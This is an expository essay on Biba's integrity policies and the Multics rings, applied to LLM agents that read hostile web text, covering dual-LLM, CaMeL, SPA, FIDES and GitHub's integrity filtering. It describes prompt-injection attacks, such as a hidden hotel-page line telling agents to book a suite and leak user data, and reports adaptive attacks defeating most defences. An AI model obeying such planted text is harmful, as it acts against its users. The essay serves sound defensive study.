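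Their solution loses part of low-water-mark's appeal because some reads now fail. It amounts to strict integrity while a program has trusted work in progress and low-water-mark the rest of the time. That seems a sensible tradeoff for ordinary software, which already handles files it cannot open. It does not help a program that needs the untrusted data to finish the trusted file, and no version of the policy could, because T3.1 rules out that transfer.

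### Lowering the objects as well

Biba also considered letting the write in step 4 go ahead and marking the result as less trustworthy. In this variant a subject still falls when it reads a less trusted object, and an object falls when a less trusted subject writes to it:

- after s observes o, il′(s) = min{il(s), il(o)};
- after s modifies o, il′(o) = min{il(s), il(o)}.

The logistics program drops to CONFIDENTIAL at step 3 as before. When it updates the schedule at step 4, the schedule drops to CONFIDENTIAL too. The lower label shows that the schedule may no longer deserve SECRET trust. Purdue University's slides describe a narrower version that relaxes only the rule for writing. According to the slides, an object's level then has to represent the quality of its contents, not its importance. The convoy schedule is as important to the army after step 4 as before, even though its level has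 dropped.

Lowering the label does not restore the contents. A CONFIDENTIAL program could overwrite the TOP SECRET route database with nonsense, and the system would relabel the database as CONFIDENTIAL. Biba wrote that the variant does not prevent improper modifications but makes sure they are "apparent". His three main policies all prevent this kind of direct sabotage.

The loss of trust also spreads between files and programs. Every SECRET program that reads the demoted schedule falls to CONFIDENTIAL, and so does every SECRET file that those programs then write. Levels never recover, and Biba warned that careless behaviour would leave every subject and object at the lowest level of anything accessed. ADEPT-50's tendency to overclassify files was a milder form of the same problem, because its mark applied only to new files and each job began with a clean record. Biba concluded that the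 object variant "seems ill-suited to a computer system environment".

### Recording corruption and blocking nothing

The low-water-mark integrity audit policy goes further and enforces no restrictions at all. Each subject and object has a second label, its current corruption level, written cl. It changes as follows:

- after s observes o, cl′(s) = min{cl(s), cl(o)};
- after s modifies o, cl′(o) = min{cl(s), cl(o)}.

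The ordinary integrity levels stay where they are. If each corruption level starts out equal to the integrity level, any gap that opens between them shows how far contamination may have gone. After step 4 the convoy schedule would still be labelled SECRET, with a corruption level of CONFIDENTIAL. The three versions of low-water-mark treat the same write differently:

| Version | Program after step 3 | Write in step 4 | Schedule after step 4 |
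|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water-mark for subjects | CONFIDENTIAL | refused | SECRET |
| Low-water-mark for subjects and objects | CONFIDENTIAL | allowed | CONFIDENTIAL |
| Audit policy | SECRET, corruption level CONFIDENTIAL | allowed | SECRET, corruption level CONFIDENTIAL |

An object's corruption level is the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into it. This is a worst-case estimate, since the logistics program might have read the road reports and ignored them. Biba noted that an investigator could refine the estimate by tracing the accesses that a program actually used to modify an object.

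Biba saw a limited use for the audit policy at sites where generally well-behaved people share information and even the ring policy might be too much trouble to enforce. Administrators there could use corruption levels to identify which databases needed checking. But the policy reveals a compromise only after it has happened, and Biba called it "useless" for preventing one.

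## The ring policy: allow any read and rely on the reader

Biba's ring policy lets the logistics program read the road reports and then update the convoy schedule, which neither strict integrity nor low-water-mark allows. The kernel still stops less trusted programs from changing the schedule directly. But it doesn't restrict the logistics program's writes based on what the program has read, so the program itself must keep false reports out of the schedule.

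### Two axioms and no refusals

The MITRE report defines the policy with axioms A3.4 and A3.5.

| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A3.4 | s modifies o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s) | A subject may write only objects at or below its own level. |
| A3.5 | s₁ invokes s₂ ⇒ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | A subject may call only subjects at or below its own level. |

The ring policy keeps strict integrity's rules for writing and calling. It has no axiom for observation, so a subject may read any object, including one whose level is neither above nor below its own. The levels of subjects and objects never change.

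The logistics program starts at SECRET and stays there through all five steps:

| Step | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the TOP SECRET route database | none needed | allowed |
| 2. Write the SECRET convoy schedule | SECRET ≤ SECRET holds | allowed |
| 3. Read the CONFIDENTIAL road reports | none needed | allowed |
| 4. Write the SECRET convoy schedule | SECRET ≤ SECRET holds | allowed |
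| 5. Write the CONFIDENTIAL road reports | CONFIDENTIAL ≤ SECRET holds | allowed |

If a report lists a bridge as closed, the program can enter a detour in the schedule at step 4, whether the report is genuine or forged.

### A path that leads upward

Steps 3 and 4 are enough to show that no theorem like T3.1 or T3.2 holds here. Let o₁ be the road reports, s the logistics program and o₂ the schedule, so that

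il(o₁) = CONFIDENTIAL and il(s) = il(o₂) = SECRET.

The program may observe o₁ because no axiom forbids it, and it may modify o₂ because A3.4 requires only il(o₂) ≤ il(s). Information can therefore pass from o₁ to o₂. The theorem would require il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁), but here that means SECRET ≤ CONFIDENTIAL, which is false.

The proofs of T3.1 and T3.2 need il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) from each write and il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ) from each read. The ring policy supplies only the first. For a path of any length, all that remains is

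il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(sₙ),

which means that the last subject on the path must be at least as trusted as the object it writes. An attacker who wants to corrupt the schedule has to work through a program that already has permission to change it.

Once a path exists, the kernel can no longer guarantee that the schedule is uncorrupted, though the program may have discarded every report it read.

A program also cannot protect itself by restricting what it reads. Suppose a SECRET fuel-planning program never opens anything below SECRET, as strict integrity would require. It reads the convoy schedule, which is labeled SECRET. If the logistics program has let a forged closure into that schedule, the fuel plan will be wrong too. Programs can rely on a SECRET label only if every program able to write SECRET objects handles its input properly.

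### What a site gains

Biba accepted these weaker assurances in return for much more flexibility. A subject can read and write every object at or below its own level, not just those at that level. The logistics program can open the road reports, correct an entry and save the file without leaving SECRET. Because levels are fixed, the policy also avoids the lock-outs and half-written files that demotion can cause.

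Under the ring policy, a high integrity level no longer restricts what a subject can read, so adding a compartment to its level only gives it more authority. This makes levels easier to choose but removes a practical reason for keeping them low. Least privilege then depends on whoever assigns the levels to keep them no higher than necessary.

The ring policy also makes delegation possible. A CONFIDENTIAL helper still can't return control to a SECRET caller, but it can write its result to a CONFIDENTIAL file, which the caller may now read.

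The ring policy protects against direct sabotage as strongly as strict integrity does, so Biba could offer it as an alternative where strict integrity is too cumbersome. His argument is most persuasive for a site where a few well-understood programs have to read untrusted data, because someone could realistically check those programs.

### The duty to validate

Because the ring policy lets a subject read data at any integrity level, each subject must validate what it reads. According to MITRE's report, the subject is responsible for any corruption of data and programs at its own level, and some form of program verification must show that no such corruption occurs. According to Purdue University's slides, the policy assumes that a program at a given level can be trusted to process any input correctly and produce output fit for that level.

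The logistics program might compare each bridge in the road reports with the route database, reject impossible dates and wait for a second report before closing a main road. These checks catch obvious errors more easily than deliberate forgeries, because a forged report that names a real bridge and gives a plausible date looks just like a genuine one. To tell them apart, the program would need a more trusted source, such as confirmation from an army engineer.

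Biba's plans for the Multics kernel show how much care validation takes even when the input is small. The kernel has to read arguments from untrusted programs. It must check that the caller may access each argument's location and that the kernel's specification provides for the value. The kernel's correctness proof assumes such values, so a missing check would undermine it. A caller might also change an argument after the kernel has checked it, so Biba proposed that the kernel copy the arguments into its own storage on entry and check the copies once.

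Code is harder to validate than data. Since Biba counts execution as observation, the ring policy lets a SECRET program run a CONFIDENTIAL library routine, which then acts with the SECRET program's permissions. He suggested that programs could check at run time that they had the proper routine. Such a check identifies the routine but does not show that it is safe. He preferred that the kernel use no outside data or procedures apart from its arguments, and that it keep its own copy of any library code its compiler needed.

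Under the ring policy, proof has to cover the kernel and every program that reads data below its own integrity level and then writes above the level of that data. There is no comparable proof for a language model, so the case for trusting one to read hostile text has to rest on tests.

### The comparison with secrecy

Biba compared dropping A3.6, strict integrity's rule for reading, to dropping the *-property from Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules. The *-property bans writing to a lower security level. Without it, the simple security condition, which bans reading from a higher one, still keeps an uncleared user out of a secret file. But a Trojan horse in a cleared user's program can copy that file into an unclassified one, as it could on ADEPT-50.

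The ring policy's rule for writing stops an untrusted program from altering the schedule, just as the simple security condition stops an uncleared user from reading the secret file. Both would need a second rule to constrain an authorised program that acts for someone else without its user's knowledge.

Biba concluded that the ring policy offers "no effective protection" against indirect sabotage, because any defence would have to be outside the kernel and nobody could give assurances about such defences. This is hard to reconcile with his demand for program verification, which would supply that kind of assurance. He probably thought verification necessary but did not expect sites to carry it out for ordinary user programs. This is also suggested by a footnote in the MITRE report, which states that the policy's assurances are weaker if nobody verifies the properties of those programs.

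### The hardware rings of Multics

Biba named the policy after the protection rings in the Multics hardware. In both, privileged code can read less privileged data without losing its privileges, but they are separate mechanisms. Schroeder and Saltzer's *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (1972) presents the rings as a generalisation of the usual division between a computer's supervisor and its users' programs. Each process has eight rings, from ring 0, the most privileged, to ring 7, the least. Anything a program may read or write from one ring, it may also read or write from every lower-numbered ring. The core of the supervisor runs in ring 0, the rest of it in ring 1, and ordinary user programs in ring 4. Users can put protected subsystems in rings 2 and 3, and can use ring 5 to test programs or run borrowed ones they do not trust.

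Biba listed four differences between these rings and his mandatory policy:

- The Multics processor supports the rings directly in hardware.
- The rings separate procedures inside a single process, whereas the mandatory policy gives the whole process one level.
- A suitably privileged program can change ring assignments, which makes the rings discretionary. No user can change a mandatory integrity level.
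- The rings allow more kinds of call. A program may call a more privileged procedure if that procedure accepts calls from the program's ring, while A3.5 forbids every such call.

Biba's axiom A3.18 states the rule for calls. Write r(s) for the ring in which s runs, and lir(s) and uir(s) for the lowest and highest rings from which a more privileged s accepts calls. Then s₁ may invoke s₂ only if

r(s₁) ≤ r(s₂), or r(s₂) < r(s₁) and lir(s₂) ≤ r(s₁) ≤ uir(s₂).

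The first alternative covers calls to equally or less privileged procedures, and the second covers calls to more privileged ones. Calls of the second kind must enter at fixed points called gates. In Biba's plan, gates into the kernel would run in ring 1 and accept calls from rings 2 and 3, where the operating system ran.

Multics also restricts reading, while the mandatory ring policy does not, a difference Biba's list does not mention. Each object in Multics has a highest-numbered ring from which programs may read it, so a program in ring 4 cannot read the supervisor's private data.

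The hardware is also stricter about code. Schroeder and Saltzer explain that the highest ring from which a program may write to a procedure is also the lowest ring in which that procedure may run. If programs in ring 4 can write to a procedure, it can't run in rings 0 to 3, and a supervisor procedure that calls it must switch to ring 4 first. Under the mandatory policy, a trusted process could run the same procedure and keep all its permissions.

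The processor even performs part of the validation that the mandatory policy leaves to the program. When a supervisor procedure follows an address that may have come from its caller, the processor works out an effective ring for that one access. At each stored address along the way it takes

effective ring = max(effective ring so far, ring recorded with the address, highest ring able to write where the address is stored).

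The processor then checks the access as though the procedure were running in the effective ring. Since higher numbers mean less privilege, this resembles a low-water-mark that applies to a single memory reference and does not change the procedure's own ring. A caller therefore can't trick the supervisor into reading or overwriting anything the caller could not access itself. The processor does not check the value at the address, so the supervisor procedure still has to check it.

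Rings are ordered in a single line, so when two programs run in different rings of a process, the less privileged one has no protection from the other. Integrity levels avoid this limitation because they include compartments, which allow two programs to have levels where neither is above the other. Neither program can then modify the other's files.

### The three policies side by side

The low-water-mark column describes Biba's main version, in which only the levels of subjects change.

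| | Strict integrity | Low-water-mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| May levels change? | No | A subject's level may fall but never rises; objects keep theirs | No |
| Which reads are allowed? | Objects at or above the subject's level | Any object, but reading one that is not at or above the subject's level lowers the subject | Any object |
| Which writes are allowed? | Objects at or below the subject's level | Objects at or below the subject's current level | Objects at or below the subject's level |
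| What is guaranteed? | No direct sabotage; every path ends at or below the level where it began (T3.2) | The same (T3.1) | No direct sabotage; nothing about paths |
| What is assumed about the subject? | Its output is fit for its own level if all its input comes from that level or above | Its output is fit for whatever level its reading has left it at | Its output is fit for its own level whatever it reads |

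## One web-page task under each policy

Like the logistics program, an AI agent that books travel has to act on information that strangers can edit. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a hotel's web page, save notes on the rooms, book the cheapest one and email the details to a colleague. An attacker has hidden a line in the page instructing agents to book the expensive suite and put the user's data in the booking's comments field. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives both instructions as examples of what a hotel description might contain.

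This task needs only two integrity levels, untrusted and, above it, trusted. The user's request is trusted, and the agent starts at the same level. The page is untrusted, and so is the notes file, a scratch file that nothing important depends on. The booking is trusted because it commits the user to pay. The email is trusted because the colleague will assume the user vouches for it.

| Step | Strict integrity | Low-water-mark | Ring |
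|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the user's request (trusted) | allowed | allowed; agent stays trusted | allowed |
| 2. Read the hotel page (untrusted) | refused | allowed; agent becomes untrusted | allowed |
| 3. Save notes (untrusted) | allowed, but the agent has no room details to save | allowed | allowed |
| 4. Book the cheapest room (trusted) | allowed, but the agent does not know which room is cheapest | refused | allowed |
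| 5. Email the colleague (trusted) | allowed, but the agent can only report that it could not read the page | refused | allowed |

The table treats booking and emailing as writes. Treating the booking service and the mail program as subjects that the agent invokes would give the same results, because all three policies put the same condition on invoking as on writing.

Under strict integrity, the model sees neither the planted line nor the room prices. Under the low-water-mark policy, the agent can find the cheapest room and write it down, but it can't book it. Only the agent under the ring policy books a room, but the planted line may lead it to book the suite instead of the cheapest room.

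Theorems T3.1 and T3.2 rule out the task the user has asked for. Choosing a room from the page and booking it moves information from an untrusted object to a trusted one. The theorems require il(booking) ≤ il(page), but the booking has the higher integrity level. Any system that completes the task as the user described it must therefore make an exception, and agent designs differ mainly in where they make it.

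### What the page changes

Applying the policies to an agent requires deciding what the subject is. Biba's MITRE report defines observation by whether reading affects the subject's next state, so one way to decide is to ask which part of the agent a hostile page changes.

Reading a page does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The same weights may be serving many other users at that moment, and it would make little sense for one hostile page to demote all of their agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the model as a function:

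model(messages so far, available tools) = a tool call or an answer.

The function stays the same between turns, while the list of messages grows. Once the hotel page is on that list, the model's next step can depend on it. The subject is therefore the running agent, meaning the model plus its current context, and reading can contaminate only the context.

Two contexts running on the same weights are therefore separate subjects and can have different integrity levels. Several of the designs below depend on this.

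Deleting the page from the context may not restore the agent's integrity, because the model may already have written text influenced by the page, and that text stays in the context. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues encounter this problem with a medical chatbot. One of their designs deletes the patient's message before the model presents a diagnosis but keeps the model's summary of the symptoms, which a malicious message could have shaped. A stricter version deletes the summary as well.

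Of Biba's three policies, only low-water-mark records this change. Strict integrity prevents it by keeping the page out of the context. Under the ring policy, the agent still has a trusted label after step 2, even though its context contains the planted line.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) also applies Biba's work to agents but merges two of his policies. In its version of his rule, a subject may not read less trusted data unless the subject's level drops to match. Biba put the ban on reading in strict integrity (A3.6) and the drop in low-water-mark (A3.1). The merged rule behaves like low-water-mark, since an agent can always read the page by dropping to the page's level. At step 2, the difference between the two policies determines whether the model sees the planted line.

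### A planner that never sees the page

The agent design closest to strict integrity splits the work between two contexts. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed it in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged large language model (LLM) receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined LLM processes untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them, carries out the tool calls and stores the results.

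For the hotel task, the pattern would work as follows:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which requests the hotel page.
2. The controller fetches the page and stores it under a name, VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name.
3. The privileged model requests that the quarantined model find the cheapest room in VAR1.
4. The controller gives the quarantined model the text of the page and stores the answer as VAR2.
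5. The privileged model requests three actions: save VAR2 in the notes, book VAR2 and email VAR2 to the colleague. The controller substitutes the stored text each time.

The planted line reaches only the quarantined model. Willison expects that model "to have the potential to go rogue at any moment", but it has no tools that could do damage directly.

The comparison with Biba's model is an interpretation, because Willison did not present his design as an application of it. The privileged model is a trusted subject that observes nothing below its level, as A3.6 requires. The quarantined model is an untrusted subject whose output remains untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues similarly interpret the pattern as a separation of subjects by integrity.

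Willison lets the privileged model read the quarantined model's output only if the output is one of a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that it is. The quarantined model could return a yes or no for whether breakfast is included. That answer can't carry a planted sentence, but it is still information from the page. Strict integrity would forbid the privileged model from reading it, just as it stops the logistics program from reading an untrusted helper's answer about whether a bridge is open.

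Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use. He was particularly concerned that a single mistake in a later feature could leak untrusted text to the privileged model and waste the whole effort. The pattern also assumes that the user's own messages are safe, which is false if someone has tricked the user into pasting hostile text.

### How the hotel's text reaches the booking

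The privileged model follows strict integrity, but the system as a whole does not. Suppose VAR2 contains the hotel's name and the room to book. The quarantined model took both from the page, and the controller puts them in a trusted booking. That completes an information transfer path:

page → quarantined model → VAR2 → controller → booking.

The first half is legal, since an untrusted subject reads one untrusted object and writes another. For the second half, strict integrity would require

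il(booking) ≤ il(controller) ≤ il(VAR2),

or trusted ≤ il(controller) ≤ untrusted. No level for the controller satisfies this. The controller really operates under the ring policy, because it reads untrusted text and then writes a trusted record without losing its level. It deserves that trust more than a language model does, since it copies the text without interpreting it. But an accurate copy of a false hotel name still produces a wrong booking.

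The attacker can therefore still influence which room the agent books. The quarantined model might obey the planted line and return the suite as the cheapest room. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account. An agent can follow the user's intended steps exactly and still pay the attacker. A false price or account number is enough to cause this, even without a planted instruction.

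The email has the same weakness. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that a quarantined model can put further injected instructions in a message, which would then reach the user's colleagues. If a colleague also uses an agent to handle mail, the attack could spread to that agent.

The separation still prevents the planted line from adding a step, such as forwarding the user's mailbox, because the privileged model never reads that line. The line also can't put the user's personal data in the comments field unless the quarantined model or the privileged model's plan supplies that data.

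If the user wanted to compare several hotels, the agent could run a separate quarantined model on each page, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce pattern. Each model would return a rating or a price in a fixed format, and ordinary software would pick the best. A page containing the instruction "always book this hotel" could improve its own rating but could not lower a competitor's.

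### CaMeL and checks on individual values

In April 2025 Willison added a note to his proposal saying that CaMeL (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), a Google DeepMind system, addressed a flaw in it. According to Willison, CaMeL turns the user's command into steps in a language resembling Python and checks the inputs and outputs of each step to make sure data goes only to the right places.

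Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this kind of design with a short program that emails a calendar to the user's boss. A similar program for the hotel task might be:

```
page = web.read(hotel_address)
room = LLM("find the cheapest room", page)
notes.write(room)
booking.create(room)
email.write(room, colleague)
```

The privileged model writes the program before any software has fetched the page. An interpreter then runs the program, and the quarantined model handles the second line. The privileged model never receives the contents of `page` or `room`, so the planted line cannot change the program.

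CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it. Girrens and Wang explain that these records are called capabilities and that each tool has a policy that checks them. The booking tool's policy might require the hotel and room to come from the user's own request. The fourth line would then fail, because `room` came from the page. Another policy might accept room details from the hotel's page, and the transfer path would then go through.

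CaMeL is therefore stricter than the dual-LLM pattern only to the extent that its tool policies are strict. Unlike strict integrity, which has one rule for all objects, CaMeL suits tools that need different rules. But Girrens and Wang point out that its guarantee depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, is closer to that. Its planner also writes a complete plan first, but SPA checks the integrity of every flow in the plan before any tool runs. If the booking tool requires trusted input, SPA would reject the hotel plan without fetching the page. They cite Biba for this integrity rule and acknowledge that it prevents agents from completing many legitimate tasks.

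SPA also tracks decisions that depend on untrusted data. Suppose the user names a room and asks the agent to book it only if the page lists breakfast as included. The booking would contain no text from the page, but the page would determine whether the agent made it. A system that checked only the text entering the booking would miss that dependence.

### GitHub's minimum integrity setting

GitHub, a service for hosting and developing software, applies a rule much like strict integrity in its agentic workflows. These are automated jobs in which an agent works on a code repository, for example by sorting bug reports. GitHub's documentation describes a setting called `min-integrity`, which specifies how trusted an item must be before the agent can see it. The levels run from highest to lowest:

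merged > approved > unapproved > none > blocked.

Code in the main branch is "merged". Content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators is "approved", and content from other contributors is generally "unapproved". Everything else is "none", except content from users the maintainers have blocked. If the minimum is "approved", as it is by default for public repositories, a gateway removes every item below that level before the model receives the results. It then logs a reason such as "Resource has lower integrity than agent requires."

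GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives the underlying rules in terms of sets of tags. Leaving secrecy aside, they are:

- the agent may read an item if tags(agent) ⊆ tags(item);
- the agent may write an item if tags(item) ⊆ tags(agent).

Replacing ⊆ with ≤ turns these rules into A3.6 and A3.7. GitHub Next presents the rules as decentralised information flow control, a general method for tracking secrecy and integrity, so the comparison with Biba is again an interpretation of the design.

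The logistics program gets an explicit refusal, whereas GitHub's gateway filters the list it returns. An agent that asks for all open bug reports receives a shorter list with no notice that anything is missing, so it may not realise that it needs another source.

The setting covers GitHub content and would not affect an agent that reads the hotel page through a web tool. GitHub has an advantage because it records who wrote each comment and whether a maintainer has merged each change. Ordinary web pages lack comparable information, so an agent's developers would probably have to treat nearly all of them as untrusted.

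### FIDES and the context label

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, is the closest of these designs to low-water-mark. They build it up from a simpler planner, meaning the software that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. This simpler planner attaches a label to every message and keeps a label for the context as a whole. When a message arrives, it updates the context label:

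new context label = old context label ⊔ message label.

The symbol ⊔ is the join, which gives the lowest label at or above two given labels. Costa and colleagues put trusted (T) below untrusted (U), the reverse of Biba's order, so T ⊔ U = U. Biba would write min{trusted, untrusted} = untrusted. Under both formulas, the agent's integrity drops when it reads the page. Costa and colleagues describe their work as information-flow control, and matching it to low-water-mark is an interpretation of their design.

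The labels develop as follows in the hotel task:

| Message added to the context | Message label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | T | T |
| The model's request to read the page | T | T |
| The hotel page | U | U |
| The model's request to save notes | U | U |
| The model's request to book a room | U | U |

The model's later requests are untrusted because they come from an untrusted context. The planner does not check whether the page actually influenced them, and Biba's rule does not require such a check either.

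Before each tool call, the system checks a policy. One policy that Costa and colleagues propose allows a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted:

label of call ⊔ label of argument 1 ⊔ … ⊔ label of argument n = T.

The booking fails this test. The agent can save the notes if the developers do not classify saving them as consequential. In the algorithm as given, a failed check ends the run, so the agent would not reach the email. Biba's kernel would refuse the booking but let the program continue.

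Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a similar rule for agents in general. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its developers must make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. Like low-water-mark, the rule lets the agent read the page and then limits what it can do.

The agent can follow the rule by committing to its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. In this plan-then-execute pattern, it would plan to read the page, save notes, make a booking and send an email, and the page could not add a fifth action. This resembles the advice that a low-water-mark program should do its trusted writing before its untrusted reading, since the agent fixes the plan while its context is still trusted. But the agent can't choose the room until it has read the page, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues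 acknowledge that an injection can still alter the inputs to the planned calls.

### How FIDES puts off the demotion

FIDES avoids some demotions by hiding untrusted results from the planner's model. If a tool result would lower the context label, FIDES stores it in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the context. Other results go directly into the context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of Willison's dual-LLM pattern, because both can keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

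Once the hotel page is in a variable, the planner's model can pass the variable to a tool unread or have a quarantined model extract something from it, and either way the context stays trusted. It can also inspect the variable, which puts the page in its context and lowers the context's label to untrusted. Inspection is necessary when the agent has to read the page to decide what to do next, as it would if the user asked it to follow the hotel's instructions for reserving a room.

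Each variable keeps its own label, so a trusted call can have an untrusted argument. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool whose policy requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. Step 5 could succeed under such a policy because the colleague's address comes from the user and only the body of the email comes from the page.

The booking is more difficult because the untrusted argument is the room itself. If the policy requires a trusted room, the booking fails. If it accepts an untrusted room, the page can influence what the user pays for, as in the dual-LLM pattern. FIDES can enforce the low-water-mark result or allow an exception to it, but it cannot determine whether the exception is safe in a particular case.

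FIDES can also limit how much information passes through an exception. The quarantined model's output must fit a type that the planner specifies, such as yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text. FIDES records this type as part of the label. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a choice among eight rooms that the user has listed as acceptable carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. That leaves little space for a planted instruction, but it is enough to select the most expensive room on the list. The limit therefore works best when every option is acceptable to the user.

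Integrity labels do not show whether information is private. FIDES tracks confidentiality separately by recording who may read each piece of data. A confidentiality policy could stop the agent from putting the user's personal data in the comments field, even if the integrity policy allowed the booking.

### A trained model with all its tools

The ring policy corresponds to an agent that relies on its model to resist the planted line. Such an agent can be built like Costa and colleagues' most basic planner, which has no labels, adds every tool result to the context and carries out every tool call the model requests. The developers then train the model to ignore instructions that arrive in tool results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this kind of adversarial training among existing defences, and GitHub Next notes that most models have some training to ignore malicious instructions.

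In the hotel task, such an agent reads the page and keeps access to the notes, booking and mail tools. If the training works, it ignores the planted line, books the cheapest room and emails the colleague. The attacker still has no direct access to the user's bookings, just as the ring policy stops an untrusted program from writing directly to the convoy schedule. But if the model follows the planted line, nothing outside the model checks whether the booking came from the user's request or the page.

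Developers who train a model in this way are not usually trying to implement Biba's ring policy, but the model has to validate what it reads, as Biba required of each subject. Unlike the arguments to the Multics kernel, a hotel page has no specification to check it against. Narisetty and colleagues compare the problem with attacks on databases, where programmers can separate a query from its data because the query language has a formal grammar. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the model has to make the distinction itself, and developers can only test how often it succeeds.

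Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would not fully meet Biba's requirement. The hotel page might list the suite at a false low price without giving the agent any instructions. The agent would choose the suite because it was trying to follow the user's request. Strict integrity and low-water-mark both keep the false price out of the booking because they restrict all information from the page. Before paying, the ring agent would have to check the price against a source it had more reason to trust, such as the final total from the booking service.

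## Whether an agent can be trusted to read hostile text

The ring policy lets the hotel agent read the attacker's page and keep its authority to book, so the safety of the booking depends on how the model handles the planted line. With ordinary software, designers can reduce this kind of risk by letting a trusted program read an untrusted file but not run it.

### Reading without running

Biba treated executing a file as a form of observation, so his policies have no separate rule for it. Shirley and Schell (1981), in *Mechanism Sufficiency Validation by Assignment*, separated the two. Working at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, they described a program integrity policy that restricts modifying and executing but leaves ordinary reading alone. If PI(x) is the program integrity of a subject or object x, the policy has two conditions:

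- s modifies o ⇒ PI(o) ≤ PI(s);
- s executes o ⇒ PI(s) ≤ PI(o).

The condition on modifying is the same as in the ring policy. The condition on executing is strict integrity's rule for observation, applied only when the subject runs what it reads. A SECRET logistics program could therefore read the CONFIDENTIAL road reports but not run a CONFIDENTIAL routine for finding the best route. This removes an attacker's easiest way in, because a routine has all the permissions of the program that runs it.

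Multics could already enforce this policy. Shirley and Schell assigned four classes of program (kernel, supervisor, utility and user) to rings 0 to 3 and found that the hardware allowed no access that the policy forbade. But the rings could not enforce strict integrity, because a program in ring 0 can read anything that a program in ring 3 can.

Shirley and Schell acknowledged that their policy leaves some risk of indirect modification. A forged report of a road closure can still change the convoy schedule if the logistics program accepts it. But an attacker who can supply only data can affect the program only through its existing instructions. The program might look for a bridge name and a date in each report, in which case an instruction to forward someone's mail would have no effect. A reviewer can read the program's code and work out the most harm a false report could do.

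Bugs can break this boundary, for example when oversized input overflows into memory that holds a program's instructions. Hardware designers responded by letting the operating system mark regions of memory as not executable. The processor then will not run anything stored there.

### One sequence for instructions and data

A language model receives the user's request and the hotel page as one sequence of text. Developers can put markers around the page and tell the model not to obey anything between them, but the model has to interpret the markers too. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested nine models in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for keeping the two apart.

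They also proposed a way to measure how well a model separates them in practice. Treat the model as a function g that takes an instruction and some data. Let s be the task, d the data and x a probe, which is an unrelated instruction. The separation score is the average, over many such triples, of

D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d)),

where + joins two pieces of text and D measures how much the model's outputs differ. The probe is in the data on the left and in the instructions on the right. If a model simply joined its two inputs, it would see s + x + d both times and score zero. A model that carried out instructions only when they were in the right place would score highly.

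D is impractical to calculate for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues used probes with a telltale answer. In one test, the model has to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes answered when placed in the instructions that are not answered when placed in the data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes in its instructions, and answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its score is 20/80, or 25%.

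On 9,160 such cases, the nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. GPT-4 scored 20.8%. A carefully chosen prompt raised that to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped to generate the test cases, which may have given it an advantage. Even with that prompt, it carried out hundreds of probes that it should only have processed. Further training raised the average score of seven other models to 95.5% but made them worse at following legitimate instructions. They answered 50.0% of the probes in their instructions, down from 67.8%.

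Those models are now old, and the probes were harmless questions not designed to deceive. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a roughly fivefold improvement on the same test after further training, with more than 94% of responses still substantive. The trained models still carried out 11.8% to 13.9% of the probes in the data.

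*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside a model. It compares how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, represents instructions and user text at successive layers. The statistical distance between the two rose from about 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell steadily towards the output. The paper interprets this to mean that the model partly distinguishes the two but loses the distinction by the time it produces its output. That is plausible, but the later layers may still be able to use the difference that remains, and other models may behave differently.

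Program integrity therefore has no obvious counterpart inside a language model. If developers count all the text a model reads as code, the rule for executing becomes strict integrity's ban on reading down, and if they count none of it as code, only the ring policy is left. A system can still separate code from data outside the model. CaMeL's interpreter, for example, never runs the hotel page as code, but the quarantined model that reads the page has no such protection.

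### Attackers who adjust to the defence

Developers have tried to make models read hostile text more reliably with special prompts, further training and filters that look for planted instructions. Many of these defences did well against static attacks, which researchers choose before testing a defence, but an attacker who knows about the defence can adapt to it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and the others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of a model. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

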